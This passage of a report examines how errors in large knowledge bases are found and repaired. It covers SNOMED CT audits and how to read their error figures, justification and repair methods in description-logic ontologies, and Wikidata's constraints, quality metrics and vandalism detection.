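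A definition can be false without contradicting anything. The rule that nobody is both male and female exposed the clerk's mistake about Julia, but SNOMED CT's logic at the time could not express rules of that kind. Wei and Bodenreider point out that nothing can be both a procedure and a part of the body, but the classifier would have accepted a concept that an author had put under both.

Assertions built only from "and" and "some" can never contradict one another, however many there are and however wrong they are. They would all be true in a world with a single object that belongs to every concept and is related to itself by every relation. A classifier can still detect other faults, such as two concepts that turn out to be equivalent or a concept that falls under itself through a chain of links.

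Schulz and colleagues proposed dividing the hierarchies into groups that cannot overlap, and showed that a slightly richer logic could express this and remain fast. A program could then catch the contradiction in their example, where a human zygote is classed as a human, and therefore as a mammal and a multicellular organism, but is also a single cell. Rector and Brandt (2008), in *Why Do It the Hard Way?*, argued for going further, since better tools and faster computers had removed many of the original reasons for a restricted logic. (Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, catches some errors with constraints that programs check separately.) Extra rules would expose some wrong links, but they would not have helped with the amputation specimen, because its error was a missing link, which creates no contradiction.

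### Where to look

The classifier took about 17 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer to process the whole 2009 edition, which had 289,000 concepts and 1.5 million relations. Experts can find errors that the classifier cannot, but they read far too slowly to cover everything, so researchers have looked for ways to direct them to the places where errors are likely.

The mistakes in the specimen hierarchy were found with a method called an abstraction network. A program groups all concepts that have the same types of relationship. One group might contain every specimen defined only by a procedure, and another every specimen defined by a procedure and a kind of damage. Within each group, the program sorts concepts under their nearest common ancestors. The highest concepts in a group should all be siblings, so an expert who sees amputation specimens beside excision samples is likely to question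 whether they are siblings. Small groups are more likely to contain errors, perhaps because their authors gave them less attention.

The method needs relationships to sort by, so it doesn't work for organisms and substances, and the network it produces can itself become too large to read. Much of the early work was on specimens, which made up 1,053 of about 270,000 concepts in 2004. Nearly half of all concepts are procedures or clinical findings, and the networks for these were too big to be of much use, so researchers had to split them by subject. Wei and Bodenreider also note that experts tend to concentrate on a small part of the terminology and may not foresee what a local change will do elsewhere.

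Other methods compare names. A person learns a lot from a concept's name, but the classifier uses only its definition, and the two may not match. Burse, McArdle and Bertolotto (2020), in *Stop-word based contextual auditing to identify inconsistencies in SNOMED*, found that "insomnia with sleep apnea" fell under insomnia but not under sleep apnoea. Its definition lacked the conditions that define sleep apnoea, so a search for patients with sleep apnoea would miss patients recorded under this concept. A reader checking the entry would probably assume the link exists because the name implies it. *How should we measure quality in SNOMED CT?*, a post on SNOMED's own discussion forum, reports that the terminology scores poorly on a measure of how well names and definitions match, and that many definitions leave out relationships that the names imply.

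Programs can also compare concepts with nearly identical names. For example, the definitions of acute injuries of the anterior and the posterior cruciate ligament should differ only in the ligament. If one has an extra parent, an expert should look at both. *Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy* used this approach for procedures. Such differences are common, partly because editors write in different styles. *Structural Patterns under X-Rays* counted 852 patterns of relationships in SNOMED CT and mentions evidence that parts of an ontology without an explicit pattern tend to have more defects.

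A third approach uses the shape of the hierarchy. If two concepts overlap, one would expect a single most general concept below both. *Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations* describes a case in which a tumour of the nerves of the trunk and a tumour of the abdomen share three such concepts, which often means that a link or an intermediate concept is missing. Its program then checks whether the definition and name of one concept are more specific than those of another. If so, it suggests a link. This can find links the classifier misses because, as with the leukocyte specimen, the more general concept is primitive.

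### What the percentages measure

These methods have produced impressive percentages, which are easy to misread.

| What the auditors examined | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures with similar names (*Evaluating lexical similarity and modeling discrepancies in the procedure hierarchy*) | 50 sets with 146 concepts | 29% of concepts inconsistent, and 58% of sets had at least one |
| Concepts that a name-based method had marked as likely to be inconsistent (2017) | A selected sample | 36.7% of concepts inconsistent |
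| Disorders with three-word names containing "and" or "with" (Burse and colleagues) | 92 concepts | 26 apparently lacked a parent |
| Missing links suggested by shape and names (2017 edition) | 223 suggestions | 185 correct (83%) |
| Missing links suggested by shape, definitions and names (*Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations*) | 150 of 982 suggestions | 118 correct (79%) |
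| Missing links suggested by swapping parts of names (2022 edition) | 100 of 3,228 suggestions | 89 correct |
| Existing links that a program suspected (2022 edition) | 52 links | 41 really wrong (79%) |

The last four rows give the share of a program's suggestions that experts accepted. These shares show that the programs are useful for directing experts' attention, but they don't measure how common errors are, since they would be just as high if SNOMED CT had very few errors and the programs had found them all.

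The other rows report how many concepts in a sample had problems, but the researchers did not draw the samples from SNOMED CT as a whole. The 36.7 per cent figure covers only concepts that a program picked because they looked suspicious. Suppose a terminology has 300,000 concepts, and a program picks 5,000, of which 37 per cent turn out to be wrong. Those 1,850 concepts are 0.6 per cent of the whole. The overall error rate would be 1.6 per cent if 1 per cent of the remaining concepts were wrong, and about 20 per cent if 20 per cent of them were. The sample cannot show which of these rates is closer to the truth, because it contains none of the remaining concepts.

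The auditors drew the sets behind the 29 per cent figure at random, but only from procedures whose names closely resemble other names. "Inconsistent" here also means that a concept's entry differs from what its neighbours suggest, so some of these concepts are plainly wrong and others may just be untidy. In Burse and colleagues' study, the 26 concepts are those that failed a rule about names, and the team had no medical expert to check whether each missing parent was a mistake. Their abstract also reports missing attributes in 69.56 per cent of cases, but that is 16 of 23 concepts they had already flagged, or 17 per cent of the 92.

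The largest number in this literature is 41,357, the number of missing links that a program suggested for the 2017 edition. If 83 per cent of these suggestions were right, about 34,000 links would have been missing, compared with the roughly 378,000 links that Bodenreider and colleagues counted in 2004. But experts checked suggestions only from small fragments of two hierarchies, and the rest may have been less accurate. The audits show that errors are numerous and that some concern very common diseases, but they do not give an overall error rate.

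### Has SNOMED CT improved?

None of these audits shows whether the error rate has fallen, because none had the same experts judge random samples of concepts from an old edition and a new one without knowing which was which. The number of suggested missing links was 41,357 for the 2017 edition, 982 in the study that used definitions and names, and 3,228 for the 2022 edition, but these figures come from different methods and don't reveal a trend. The forum post proposes going back to past editions and recalculating the measure that compares names with definitions, to see whether particular projects made a difference. It notes that this would work only in areas with detailed definitions.

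The editors correct SNOMED CT all the time. According to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026), that month's work included a review of more than 100 concepts involving alcohol, the removal of an unsuitable name from 44 disorders, and new definitions for eight measurable quantities such as blood viscosity. Most of these changes correct names or remove concepts that don't belong, and the notes include no estimate of how many errors remain. The edition also updates the list of structure, entire and part concepts, so the arrangement behind some of the anatomical errors was still in use. The notes refer to a list of known issues, which are understood and have an agreed remedy that has not yet been applied. Reasons for the delay include lack of time in the monthly cycle and the risk that a late fix would make the terminology unstable. The remaining difficulty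 with these errors is changing a system on which so much else depends.

Researchers have recently begun using language models to find errors. One team trained eight models to predict missing links and kept only the links that all eight predicted. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology Refinement with Embeddings and LLMs*, tested a more elaborate method on an ontology about metal casting. An embedding model, which represents each concept as a learned list of numbers, picked out suspicious links and possible replacements, and a language model then recommended repairs. Two experts accepted all six high-confidence repairs. That is encouraging, but a method that was right only 60 per cent of the time would get six out of six about once in twenty attempts. The test also could not show how many wrong links the embedding model missed.

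Making suggestions easier to produce will not help much if nobody can reliably tell which are right. Researchers reported in May 2026 that they had a language model write names for 100 combinations of SNOMED CT concepts. Two clinical terminologists, who did not know where the names came from, rated how well each one matched its combination. The model's names matched about as well as official ones, but the two specialists' ratings hardly agreed on new combinations. Judging a name is a different task from judging a link, but if specialists disagree as much about links, the error rate an audit reports will depend heavily on which specialists the auditors ask.

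## When a knowledge base draws a wrong conclusion, can the cause be found?

The auditors of SNOMED CT had to notice an error before they could look for its cause. Once a doctor has noticed that the terminology classifies diabetes as a disease of the abdomen, the remaining task is much better defined. Somebody has to find the few assertions, out of several hundred thousand, that produced that conclusion and decide which to change. Programs have become very good at finding them, but the decision still takes a person who knows the subject.

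### Walking back through a proof

The user of the house-wiring system found the rule with the wrong switch by tracing one false condition after another back through the proof. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* explains why this always works. Valid steps from true assertions lead only to true conclusions, so the proof of a false conclusion must contain a false assertion. The search must also end, because a proof has a finite number of steps.

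In the wiring example, the user judges eight conditions spread over four rules. The user would still judge eight if the knowledge base also described every other house in the city, because only the assertions in the proof matter.

The procedure requires the user to know whether each intermediate statement is true, which is hard if the names in it are vague. It also follows only one proof, so if other assertions lead to the same false conclusion, that conclusion will remain after the user corrects the first mistake.

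### Missing conclusions

When a system fails to conclude something true, there is no proof to trace. In the textbook's example, a light is on because one of the switches is down and power reaches the light by a second wire, but nobody has entered that the switch is down, so the system cannot prove that the light is on. The user starts with the rule for the light and sees that the engine has failed to prove that the light has power. The knowledge base has two rules for when the wire feeding the light is live, one for when the switch is up and one for when it is down. Both rules have failed, and nothing in the system shows which should have succeeded. The user looks at the switch, sees that it is down, and checks the rule for that position. The engine can prove everything the rule requires except the position of the switch, so that is the missing fact.

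At the fork, the user had to supply knowledge that a proof would have contained. This is easy with two rules and one switch, but a large knowledge base may have dozens of rules that could have led to a conclusion. The rule that should have led to it may also be missing. In that case, the textbook's procedure ends at a statement that the system should be able to prove, and the user has to work out what to add.

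Researchers on description logics have also found missing conclusions harder to deal with. *Connection-minimal Abduction in EL via Translation to FOL* (2022) notes that missing conclusions had received less attention than unwanted ones and that there was no standard tool for explaining them. Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2023), in *Why Not?*, describe such a tool for Protégé, an ontology editor. They demonstrate it on a pizza ontology with some lines missing, which no longer implies that every "Spicy American" pizza is spicy.

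The tool can draw a counterexample, an imaginary pizza that satisfies every line of the ontology and is a Spicy American but not a spicy pizza. This proves that the conclusion does not follow, but may not show how to fix the ontology. The tool can also suggest assertions that would restore the conclusion, which is called abduction, but there are too many possible suggestions. Adding the missing conclusion itself always works, and with one of the tool's methods the list may never end. The user can restrict the terms that suggestions may contain and ask for a few at a time, but still has to pick one that is true, because a false assertion can restore the conclusion too.

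### Justifications

When an ontology produces an unwanted conclusion, tools for description logics usually return only the assertions that the conclusion rests on, without the steps of the proof. *Justification Based Explanation in Ontologies* (Horridge, 2011) gives the standard definition of such a set, called a justification. A set of assertions J is a justification for a conclusion η in an ontology O if J is part of O, J entails η, and no proper subset of J entails η. So J is enough to produce the conclusion and contains nothing unnecessary. A conclusion can have several justifications, and some may be much longer than others.

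Suppose an ontology of animals contains these six lines, each of which holds without exception:

1. Whales live in the sea.
2. Everything that lives in the sea is a fish.
3. Fish breathe through gills.
4. Whales are mammals.
5. Mammals are warm-blooded.
6. Sharks are fish.

The engine concludes that whales breathe through gills. The justification consists of lines 1, 2 and 3, because the conclusion follows from all three together but not from any two of them.

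To compute a justification, a program can start with a small set of assertions and add more until the conclusion follows. Here it might start with lines 1 and 4, which describe whales, then add lines 2 and 5, which describe sea creatures and mammals. The conclusion follows only once it adds line 3, which describes fish. The program can stop adding lines there, so it never has to test the line about sharks. It then removes each of the five lines in turn, putting a line back only if the conclusion disappears without it. This leaves lines 1, 2 and 3.

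The program ran eight tests on this six-line ontology, while starting with the whole ontology and trying to leave out each line in turn would have taken six. But this simpler method would need more than 380,000 tests on the version of SNOMED CT that Horridge mentions. Other programs can quickly extract a part of the ontology that is certain to contain every justification for a given conclusion. In SNOMED CT, that part has about 53 assertions on average. Testing several lines at once reduces the work further.

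The same method handles contradictions. For the contradiction the two clerks created in the family example, a program would return five lines: Julia is a mother, mothers are female, Julia is a son of Ruth, sons are male, and nobody is both male and female.

All of this depends on the logic being monotonic, as Peñaloza (2020) emphasises in the survey *Axiom Pinpointing*. In a system with defaults, such as Cyc, a conclusion may be wrong because nobody entered an exception or the engine ran out of time before finding one. A list of the assertions the engine used would not show either cause.

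### Finding all of them

Suppose somebody copies "Whales are fish" from an old book into the ontology as line 7. The conclusion about gills now has a second justification, lines 3 and 7, so if an editor corrects only line 2, the ontology will still imply that whales have gills.

Horridge finds all the justifications with a method that engineers developed for diagnosing faulty machines. The program computes one justification, removes one of its lines from the ontology, and checks whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the program computes another justification from the remaining lines and repeats the process until the conclusion no longer follows. It then goes back and tries removing each of the other lines in the justifications it found. In the example, removing line 1 leaves lines 3 and 7 as a justification, and removing either of those as well ends that branch of the search.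 Removing line 2 instead of line 1 has the same result. Removing line 3 blocks the conclusion immediately. Once the program has tried every branch, it has found both justifications, and there can be no others.

The number of justifications can grow exponentially with the size of the ontology. Horridge gives an example with three lines for each i from 1 to n: X(i−1) is a kind of both P(i) and Q(i), P(i) is a kind of X(i), and Q(i) is a kind of X(i). A proof can get from X(i−1) to X(i) through either P(i) or Q(i), so each step doubles the number of justifications. With n = 10, the ontology has 30 lines, and the conclusion that X(0) is a kind of X(10) has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, justifications of 20 lines each. With n = 20, the ontology has 60 lines, and the corresponding conclusion has over a million justifications.

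Nobody could read a million justifications, but an editor can remove the conclusion by deleting one line, "X(0) is a kind of both P(1) and Q(1)", because every justification contains it. *Union and Intersection of all Justifications* (2021) presents a way to compute the lines that all justifications share without first finding any of the justifications. The editor's choice is harder when the justifications share no lines. With only ten such justifications of two lines each, there are 1,024 ways to delete one line from each.

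Most real ontologies are far from these extremes. Horridge tested 72 biomedical ontologies from a public repository, using conclusions that nobody had entered directly and allowing ten minutes for each. The program found every justification for every conclusion in 65 of the ontologies. In all but six, it took under ten seconds for 99 per cent of the conclusions. The largest number of justifications that Horridge reports from a completed search is 837 for one conclusion. Justifications averaged more than five lines in only 11 of the ontologies, although the longest had 37 lines. Kazakov and Skočovský's program PULi has since computed all the justifications for all 5,415,670 conclusions of one basic kind in SNOMED CT, according to Peñaloza.

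This is good evidence that most conclusions of a large knowledge base rest on a handful of assertions, a possibility raised at the beginning of this report. But Horridge tested only the link between a concept and its nearest parents, or between an individual and its most specific concepts. A conclusion that spans many levels of a hierarchy needs assertions from each level. A program also won't necessarily return the shortest justification. According to *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (2020), finding one below a given length is NP-complete even in a simple logic with only "and" and "some", so no known method is fast in every case.

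### Which line is wrong?

The justification for the conclusion that whales have gills contains two true lines and a false one, but the logic doesn't show which is false. Deleting any one of them would have removed the conclusion from the original six-line ontology. A zoologist would delete line 2. But if the ontology belongs to a fishing company that uses "fish" for anything its boats catch, line 2 may be what the author meant, and line 3 is the mistake. The assertions and the justification would be the same in both cases.

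With line 7 in place, an editor has to delete at least one line from each of the two justifications. There are three ways to do this without deleting more than necessary, which researchers call repairs: delete line 3 alone, lines 1 and 7, or lines 2 and 7. A program that looks for the smallest repair will choose line 3, which is true. The ontology would then still contain both false lines and classify whales as fish, and the engine could no longer conclude that sharks breathe through gills.

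This problem also arises with claims written in ordinary language. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) applies the same two steps to them. Its program finds small groups of claims that contradict one another, then picks a small set of claims to delete so that every group loses at least one. If several false claims contradict the same true one, deleting the true one is the smallest change that makes the rest consistent.

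Deleting a whole line can also remove too much. Baader, Kriegel and colleagues (2018), in *Repairing Description Logic Ontologies by Weakening Axioms*, use an ontology with two lines:

- Every professor is employed by a university and enrolled at a university.
- Anyone enrolled at a university is a student.

Together these imply that professors are students. The first line is at fault, but deleting it would also lose the correct information that universities employ professors. Baader and colleagues would replace it with a weaker line that keeps only the part about employment. (Horridge developed a finer kind of justification for such cases, which leaves out the parts of each line that the conclusion doesn't need. It would show the editor only that professors are enrolled and that enrolled people are students.)

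Weakening sometimes has to be repeated. Suppose the ontology also contains the false line "anyone employed by a university is enrolled at one". The original justification did not need it, because the line about professors already included enrolment. After the editor weakens the line about professors, they are still employed by a university, so the engine concludes that they are enrolled and therefore students. Baader and colleagues found that an earlier method overlooked this possibility, so it did not always remove the unwanted conclusion. They prove that repeating the procedure eventually works, although the number of rounds can be exponential in the worst case.

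One way to choose between repairs is to ask an expert. *On Expert Behaviors and Question Types for Efficient Query-Based Ontology Fault Localization* (Rodler, 2020) describes programs that ask true-or-false questions about the subject, such as whether every tumour causes pain. Either answer rules out at least one possible repair. For the whales, the program might first ask whether all fish breathe through gills. If the expert says yes, line 3 should stay. It might then ask whether whales live in the sea. If the expert says yes again, line 1 should stay too, and the only repair left is to delete lines 2 and 7. The expert has found both false lines without reading either of them or any justification. The Protégé plug-in OntoDebug works this way, according to *A New Expert Questioning Approach to More Efficient Fault Localization in Ontologies* (2019).

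Rodler compared programs that ask an expert about one assertion at a time with programs that may ask about several together. In experiments on faulty real-world ontologies, asking about one at a time required less work from the expert in two thirds of cases and always cut the waiting time by at least 80 per cent. But Rodler modelled the expert as a function that returns true or false, so the experiments measured only how many answers a program needs and how long it takes to choose its questions. If a real expert answered one question wrongly, the program would be led to a wrong repair.

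### Errors that nobody has reported

All of these methods start from a conclusion that somebody already knows is wrong, or from a contradiction that a program has detected. They provide strong evidence that people can pass the debug test on a monotonic knowledge base, even a very large one, but little evidence about the other two tests.

A program computes a justification only after somebody has named a conclusion, so justifications don't help people predict which conclusions the system will draw. Someone who sees lines 1, 2 and 3 together can easily predict that whales will have gills, but until the engine draws that conclusion, nobody has a reason to pick those three lines out of hundreds of thousands.

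An auditor could in principle read every conclusion. At ten seconds each, the 5.4 million from SNOMED CT would take about 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work, and the auditor would see only the links that the engine had drawn. To find missing links, the auditor would have to consider pairs of concepts with no link between them. A terminology with 300,000 concepts has about 90 billion ordered pairs, and nearly all of them are rightly unlinked.

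A false assertion can happen to give true results, as the rule with the wrong switch could, so even an auditor who read every conclusion could miss it. In an ontology that covered only cod, herring and sharks, line 2 would produce no wrong conclusions about what is a fish. The mistake would appear only when somebody added a line about whales, and that line would be true.

Explanations sometimes expose errors nobody was looking for. Alrabbaa and colleagues' tool drew an imaginary pizza with a topping that was both mozzarella and tomato, because the ontology did not state that nothing can be both a cheese and a vegetable. The user can add the missing statement from the same window. But the tool does not mark the topping as a mistake, and in their example the user sees it only after clicking the right part of the drawing.

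## What keeps Wikidata and industrial knowledge graphs correct?

Almost anyone can edit Wikidata, whereas only a small group of editors can change the published edition of SNOMED CT. Wikidata is a public knowledge graph that the Wikimedia Foundation started in 2012. Its entries, called items, describe people, places, diseases, stars and much else, and Wikipedia's pages take more and more of their facts from them. *WikiWatch* (2025), a Hasso Plattner Institute student project on Wikidata's quality, reports 118,982,713 items in September 2025. *Formalizing and Validating Wikidata's Property Constraints using SHACL and SPARQL*, by Ferranti, De Souza and colleagues, reports a little over 24,000 active editors, some of them programs, which works out to roughly 5,000 items per editor.

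About a third of Wikidata's items held only the details of scholarly articles. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, reports that the Foundation finished moving these into a separate graph in January 2026 because the citation project had outgrown what Wikidata could handle. The remaining items are still too many for anyone to read, so Wikidata depends on programs that point people to suspicious entries.

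### One statement

A Wikidata statement starts as a triple, such as "Lionel Messi, country of citizenship, Argentina". Editors can add qualifiers, such as the date the citizenship began, and references, which record the statement's source. Every statement has a rank of preferred, normal or deprecated. Editors deprecate a statement when a better one replaces it, or when people once believed it and now know it is wrong. Pluto's entry still contains the claim that it is a planet, with a deprecated rank.

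A simple query returns only the statements ranked as preferred, or those ranked as normal if none are preferred. Messi's entry lists both Spain and Argentina. If an editor marked Argentina as preferred, a simple query would stop returning Spain, although the statement about Spain would be unchanged. Someone who reads only the triples, without their ranks, will sometimes predict the wrong result.

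Unlike SNOMED CT, Wikidata is not based on a formal logic. It can contain contradictory statements, such as different dates from two sources, and no engine will derive nonsense from them. To find mistakes, the community writes separate rules, called property constraints, that describe how editors should use each property (Wikidata's word for a relation).

### Rules that only warn

One constraint on "country of citizenship" lists four values that editors should not use: Guam, American Samoa, the US Virgin Islands and the Northern Mariana Islands. A note tells them to enter the United States instead. A program can check this rule by looking at one statement.

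A constraint on "place of birth" requires the value to be some kind of location, and checking this takes several steps. Messi was born in Rosario, which Wikidata classes as a big city. Big cities are a subclass of cities, and further subclass links lead from cities to geographic locations, so the statement passes. If someone deleted the link from cities to the next class up, a checker could flag the birthplaces of a great many people whose entries nobody had edited.

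When an editor enters a value that breaks a constraint, Wikidata's software saves it and displays a warning. Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikidata's developers track their work, describes three levels of constraint. One mandatory constraint is that a statement about someone's sexual orientation should always have a reference. A normal one is that if A is the sister of B, then B should be the sister of A. A suggestion is that an entry with a date of birth should probably have a place of birth too. The software doesn't enforce even the mandatory constraints, although other editors may. It runs the checks only for logged-in editors, so anonymous editors get no warning.

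The sister rule, as the developers word it, would flag every woman who has a brother, which is a fair argument against blocking violations. The help page, quoted in Peel's *Constraint-a-thon* (2022), calls constraints "hints, not firm restrictions" and says they can have exceptions. The property "towards", for example, was meant for transport stops, and its constraint requires the subject to be one. *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues, 2021) found that all 64 uses checked broke this rule. In 28 of them the subject was a vein, because editors were using the property to record which way the blood flows. Blocking violations would have kept out this correct information about anatomy.

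Still, a constraint that sons must be male would have triggered a warning when the clerk recorded Julia as somebody's son, as long as her entry gave her sex.

### What editors removed and what they left

Shenoy and colleagues compared 311 weekly copies of Wikidata, from October 2014 to the start of 2021. They looked for three signs of poor quality: statements that editors had removed and never restored, statements they had deprecated, and statements that broke one of five common types of constraint. Wikidata had about 1.15 billion statements at the time.

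Editors had permanently removed 76.5 million statements, but much of this was tidying rather than correcting errors. More than 20 million of the removals involved merging duplicate items that described the same thing. Among the removed dates, 61.5 per cent were replaced by the same date in another format. Other edits made changes such as "Pamela C Rasmussen" to "Pamela C. Rasmussen".

Most of the 10 million deprecated statements came from astronomy. Five properties, including a star's distance and its motion across the sky, accounted for about 90 per cent of them, presumably because new surveys keep replacing old measurements. This may not mean that astronomy data is worse than other data, because contributors in that field seem to deprecate statements that contributors in other fields would delete.

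Stricter constraints were broken less often. For constraints on what kind of thing may have a property, the share of covered statements in violation was 0.08 per cent when the constraint was mandatory, 0.76 per cent when it was normal and 20 per cent when it was a suggestion. Shenoy and colleagues also counted violations of constraints on what kind of value a property may take. They estimated that fixing the mandatory violations of both types would need about 44,000 edits, and the normal and suggested ones 4.7 million.

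These rates measure agreement with the rules, but a false statement can satisfy every rule. The Hasso Plattner students give the example of an entry in which the date 14 March 1879 acquired the wrong month between June 2024 and June 2025. The wrong date is still a valid date, so no rule about formats or kinds of value would flag it.

Some evidence suggests that constraints help editors find bad statements. Among removed statements subject to a mandatory constraint on the types of things involved, a third had violated it, compared with 0.08 per cent of those that remained. But editors who work through lists of violations would produce this pattern even if the flagged statements were no more likely to be false than the rest, because they would not be checking the others.

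A violation also doesn't show what is wrong. If one person's entry lists a spouse whose entry doesn't list them back, either the second entry lacks a statement or the first has a false one. A person has to decide which, as with the whales and their gills.

Rules that depend on the class hierarchy are the hardest to apply, because contributors often confuse its two basic relations. "Instance of" links an individual to its class, as Rosario to big cities, and "subclass of" links a narrower class to a wider one. Editors had removed 935,000 subclass links and replaced nearly half of them (444,000) with instance links. The Chemical Markup Language, for example, changed from a subclass of markup languages to an instance. The confusion persists. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (2025) reports that the two relations connect over 99 per cent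 of Wikidata's entities, and repeats an earlier finding that many entities are treated as both an instance and a class.

### What exactly does a constraint forbid?

Ferranti, De Souza and colleagues estimate that 99 per cent of Wikidata's properties have at least one constraint. There are 32 types of constraint, each officially defined by a help page in ordinary English. Wikidata publishes reports of violations but not the method that produces them, and the reports list violations only up to a limit.

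Suppose a city has two population figures, 1.1 million for 2010 and 1.3 million for 2020, and a constraint says that a city should have one population. The constraint can name a qualifier, such as the date, as a separator, which allows several values as long as the qualifier differs between them. The two figures then satisfy the constraint, but a checker that ignores qualifiers would still report a violation. An earlier attempt to express ten of the constraint types in description logic left qualifiers out, so it tested some constraints without their full meaning.

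To remove such ambiguities, Ferranti and colleagues wrote every constraint type as a query in SPARQL, the standard language for searching graphs of this kind. The basic form of SHACL, the official web standard for checking such graphs, could not express two of the types and could express four more only partly or awkwardly. The SPARQL queries found a different set of violations from Wikidata's own reports, which the researchers attribute partly to ambiguity in the English definitions. Anyone can read a query to see what it counts, but Wikidata's public query service timed out on some of the most often violated constraints.

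Some of Wikidata's checks are not written as constraints. Its editing screen warns editors who write certain constraints in the wrong form, for example by naming two required properties where only one is allowed. The constraint language cannot express that restriction, so it appears to be built into the software. Someone who had read every constraint on the site would therefore still be unable to predict every warning. Cyc's specialised modules caused a similar problem on a larger scale.

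### Correcting the fact or the rule

A violation disappears if someone corrects the statement or changes the rule. Ferranti, Guimarães and colleagues, in *Formalizing Repairs for Wikidata Constraint Violations*, worked out which had happened for 13 types of constraint. They found all the violations of these constraints in copies of Wikidata from 2019 and 2023, then looked at what had changed around each violation that was only in the 2019 copy. For instance, if a person was listed with citizenship of Guam in 2019, an editor might since have changed the entry to the United States, deleted the statement, or removed Guam from the list of forbidden values.

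The table gives the results for six types. Several changes can resolve the same violation, so the percentages in a row can add up to more than 100.

| What the constraint demands | Violations resolved | Main change to the facts | Main change to rules or classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The relation holds in both directions | 3.7 million | Statement deleted, 95% | Almost none |
| The value is not on a forbidden list | 1,100 | Statement deleted, 92% | Value taken off the list, 11% |
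| The item also has some other statement | 3.7 million | Missing statement added, 61% | Constraint deleted, 39% |
| The subject is of an allowed kind | 2.6 million | Missing statement added, 12% | Constraint's settings replaced, 63% |
| There is only one value | 675,000 | Statement deleted, 24% | Constraint deleted, 73% |
| The item lacks some conflicting statement | 117,000 | Statement deleted, 17% | Conflicting property or value removed from the rule, 80% |

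Whether editors fixed a violation by changing the facts or the rule depended heavily on the type of rule. When the rule was simple, such as one requiring a relation to hold in both directions, they nearly always changed the facts. When it depended on judgement about kinds of thing, they mostly changed the rule. Adding a link to the class hierarchy helped resolve about a third of the violations of rules about what kind of thing a subject can be. In these cases the statement itself may have been correct, with the error several links away.

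One rule change can create or remove hundreds of thousands of violations. The property "position held" once required each statement to give a point in time, and dropping that requirement removed 375,000 violations without any change to politicians' entries. After 2019 the community decided that statements giving an official website, or the address of a page that describes something, should also name the page's language, which created more than 1.8 million violations. Changes to the list of occupations allowed for a film's cast members resolved 396,000 violations and created 863,000 new ones.

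A rule was not necessarily wrong just because editors changed it. Ferranti and colleagues observe that the community often deletes constraints that cause many violations, which stops the warnings about false statements as well as correct ones. Their study compares two copies of Wikidata taken four years apart, so it can show that a rule changed and a violation disappeared, but not whether anyone checked the facts first.

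### How many violations are there now?

The figures in the study of repairs add up to about 21 million violations of the 13 types in 2019 and about 193 million in 2023. By 2023, about 14 million of the 2019 violations were gone and about 185 million new ones had appeared.

Half of the 2023 total, or 95 million violations, comes from the rule that a property should have one value. The query for that rule returns every ordered pair of competing statements, so an item with two values counts twice and an item with ten counts 90 times. But violations of the other twelve types also rose, from about 18 million to about 98 million. Wikidata grew over those years, and its community wrote many more constraints. According to Ferranti and colleagues, most of the new violations came from new constraints. A rising count can therefore mean either that the data are getting worse or that people are checking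 them more thoroughly.

Wikidata's developers have a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, *analyze constraint violations*, to find out what percentage of violations are false alarms, caused by exceptions or badly written constraints, and what percentage are mistakes that need fixing. The task is still open. Without an answer, 193 million violations could include very few false statements or many.

In 2026 the German Wikimedia association, which develops Wikidata's software, began work on an overall quality metric. The first version measures how far the data obey mandatory constraints and how often statements have a reference where the property requires one. Later versions may add the share of items linked to a Wikipedia page. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Devise Global Wikidata Quality Metric MVP* (2026) notes that the analyst had data only for May 2026 and the team had not yet decided how to weight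 the two measures, so there was no trend to report.

The analyst estimates the constraint part from a sample. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Consistency of Wikidata's Data* gives the limit as 25,000 checks per session, which the analyst considers too few for hundreds of millions of claims. The sample is too small because mandatory violations are rare. At the 0.08 per cent that Shenoy and colleagues found, 25,000 checks would find about 20 of them, and chance alone could easily make that 11 or 29. The metric could appear to improve by half from one month to the next when nothing had changed. Wikidata's size matters little, because a random sample of 25,000 gives much the same precision for a small collection as for a huge one.

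### Vandalism

In July 2018 a teenager asked Siri, Apple's voice assistant, how old the comics writer Stan Lee was. Siri answered that Lee, who was still alive, had died on 2 July. Gizmodo (2018) traced the mistake to a user's edit of Lee's Wikidata entry.

The edit may not have broken any constraint, because a date of death in July 2018 has the right format and type and is plausible for a man of 95.

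Vandalism makes up a small share of edits. In a collection of 24 million manual edits from Wikidata's early years, researchers identified more than 100,000 as vandalism, or about one in 240. By 2016, Wikidata was receiving over 2 million manual edits a month (Heindorf 2016, *Vandalism Detection in Wikidata*). At the same rate of vandalism, volunteers would have had to find more than 8,000 bad edits every month. In his slides, Heindorf describes this work as tedious and says people did not detect vandalism in time. Siri repeated the false report about Lee only briefly, but journalists wrote about it, so the case is a poor guide to how long vandalism usually lasts. A false date on an obscure entry could stay much longer.

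Programs help by scoring how suspicious each edit looks. Researchers usually judge such a program by its AUC, the chance that it will score a randomly chosen bad edit higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program gets 1. *Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (2016) reports 0.991 for a method using 47 features of the edit and its circumstances, against 0.865 for the hand-written rules Wikidata was then using. More recently, *Wikidata vandalism detection with graph linguistic fusion* reports 0.846 for a new system built on a language model, against 0.687 for ORES, the detector in use on Wikidata. The lower recent numbers don't show that detection has got worse, because the two studies used different collections of edits, and the later one trained its system to predict which edits other editors would undo, a broader category than vandalism.

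Even a very good score leaves a lot of reading. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of vandalism and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of good edits. Among a million edits, 4,000 might be vandalism, and it would flag 3,600 of those along with 49,800 good ones. Only about one flagged edit in fifteen would be bad. A human still has to look at each, and the designers of the language-model system write in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) that moderators keep the final decision. They also warn that their model knows about 100 languages and Wikidata has over 300, so it may work less well for the others. (Speed is not an obstacle. The system can check about five edits a second on an ordinary processor, and 2 million edits a month is fewer than one a second.)

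### Graphs that companies own

Apple's customers could not see how its systems had arrived at the wrong answer about Stan Lee, but outsiders could find the cause because Wikidata publishes every edit with the name of the account that made it. Large companies publish no such record for the graphs they build for their own products.

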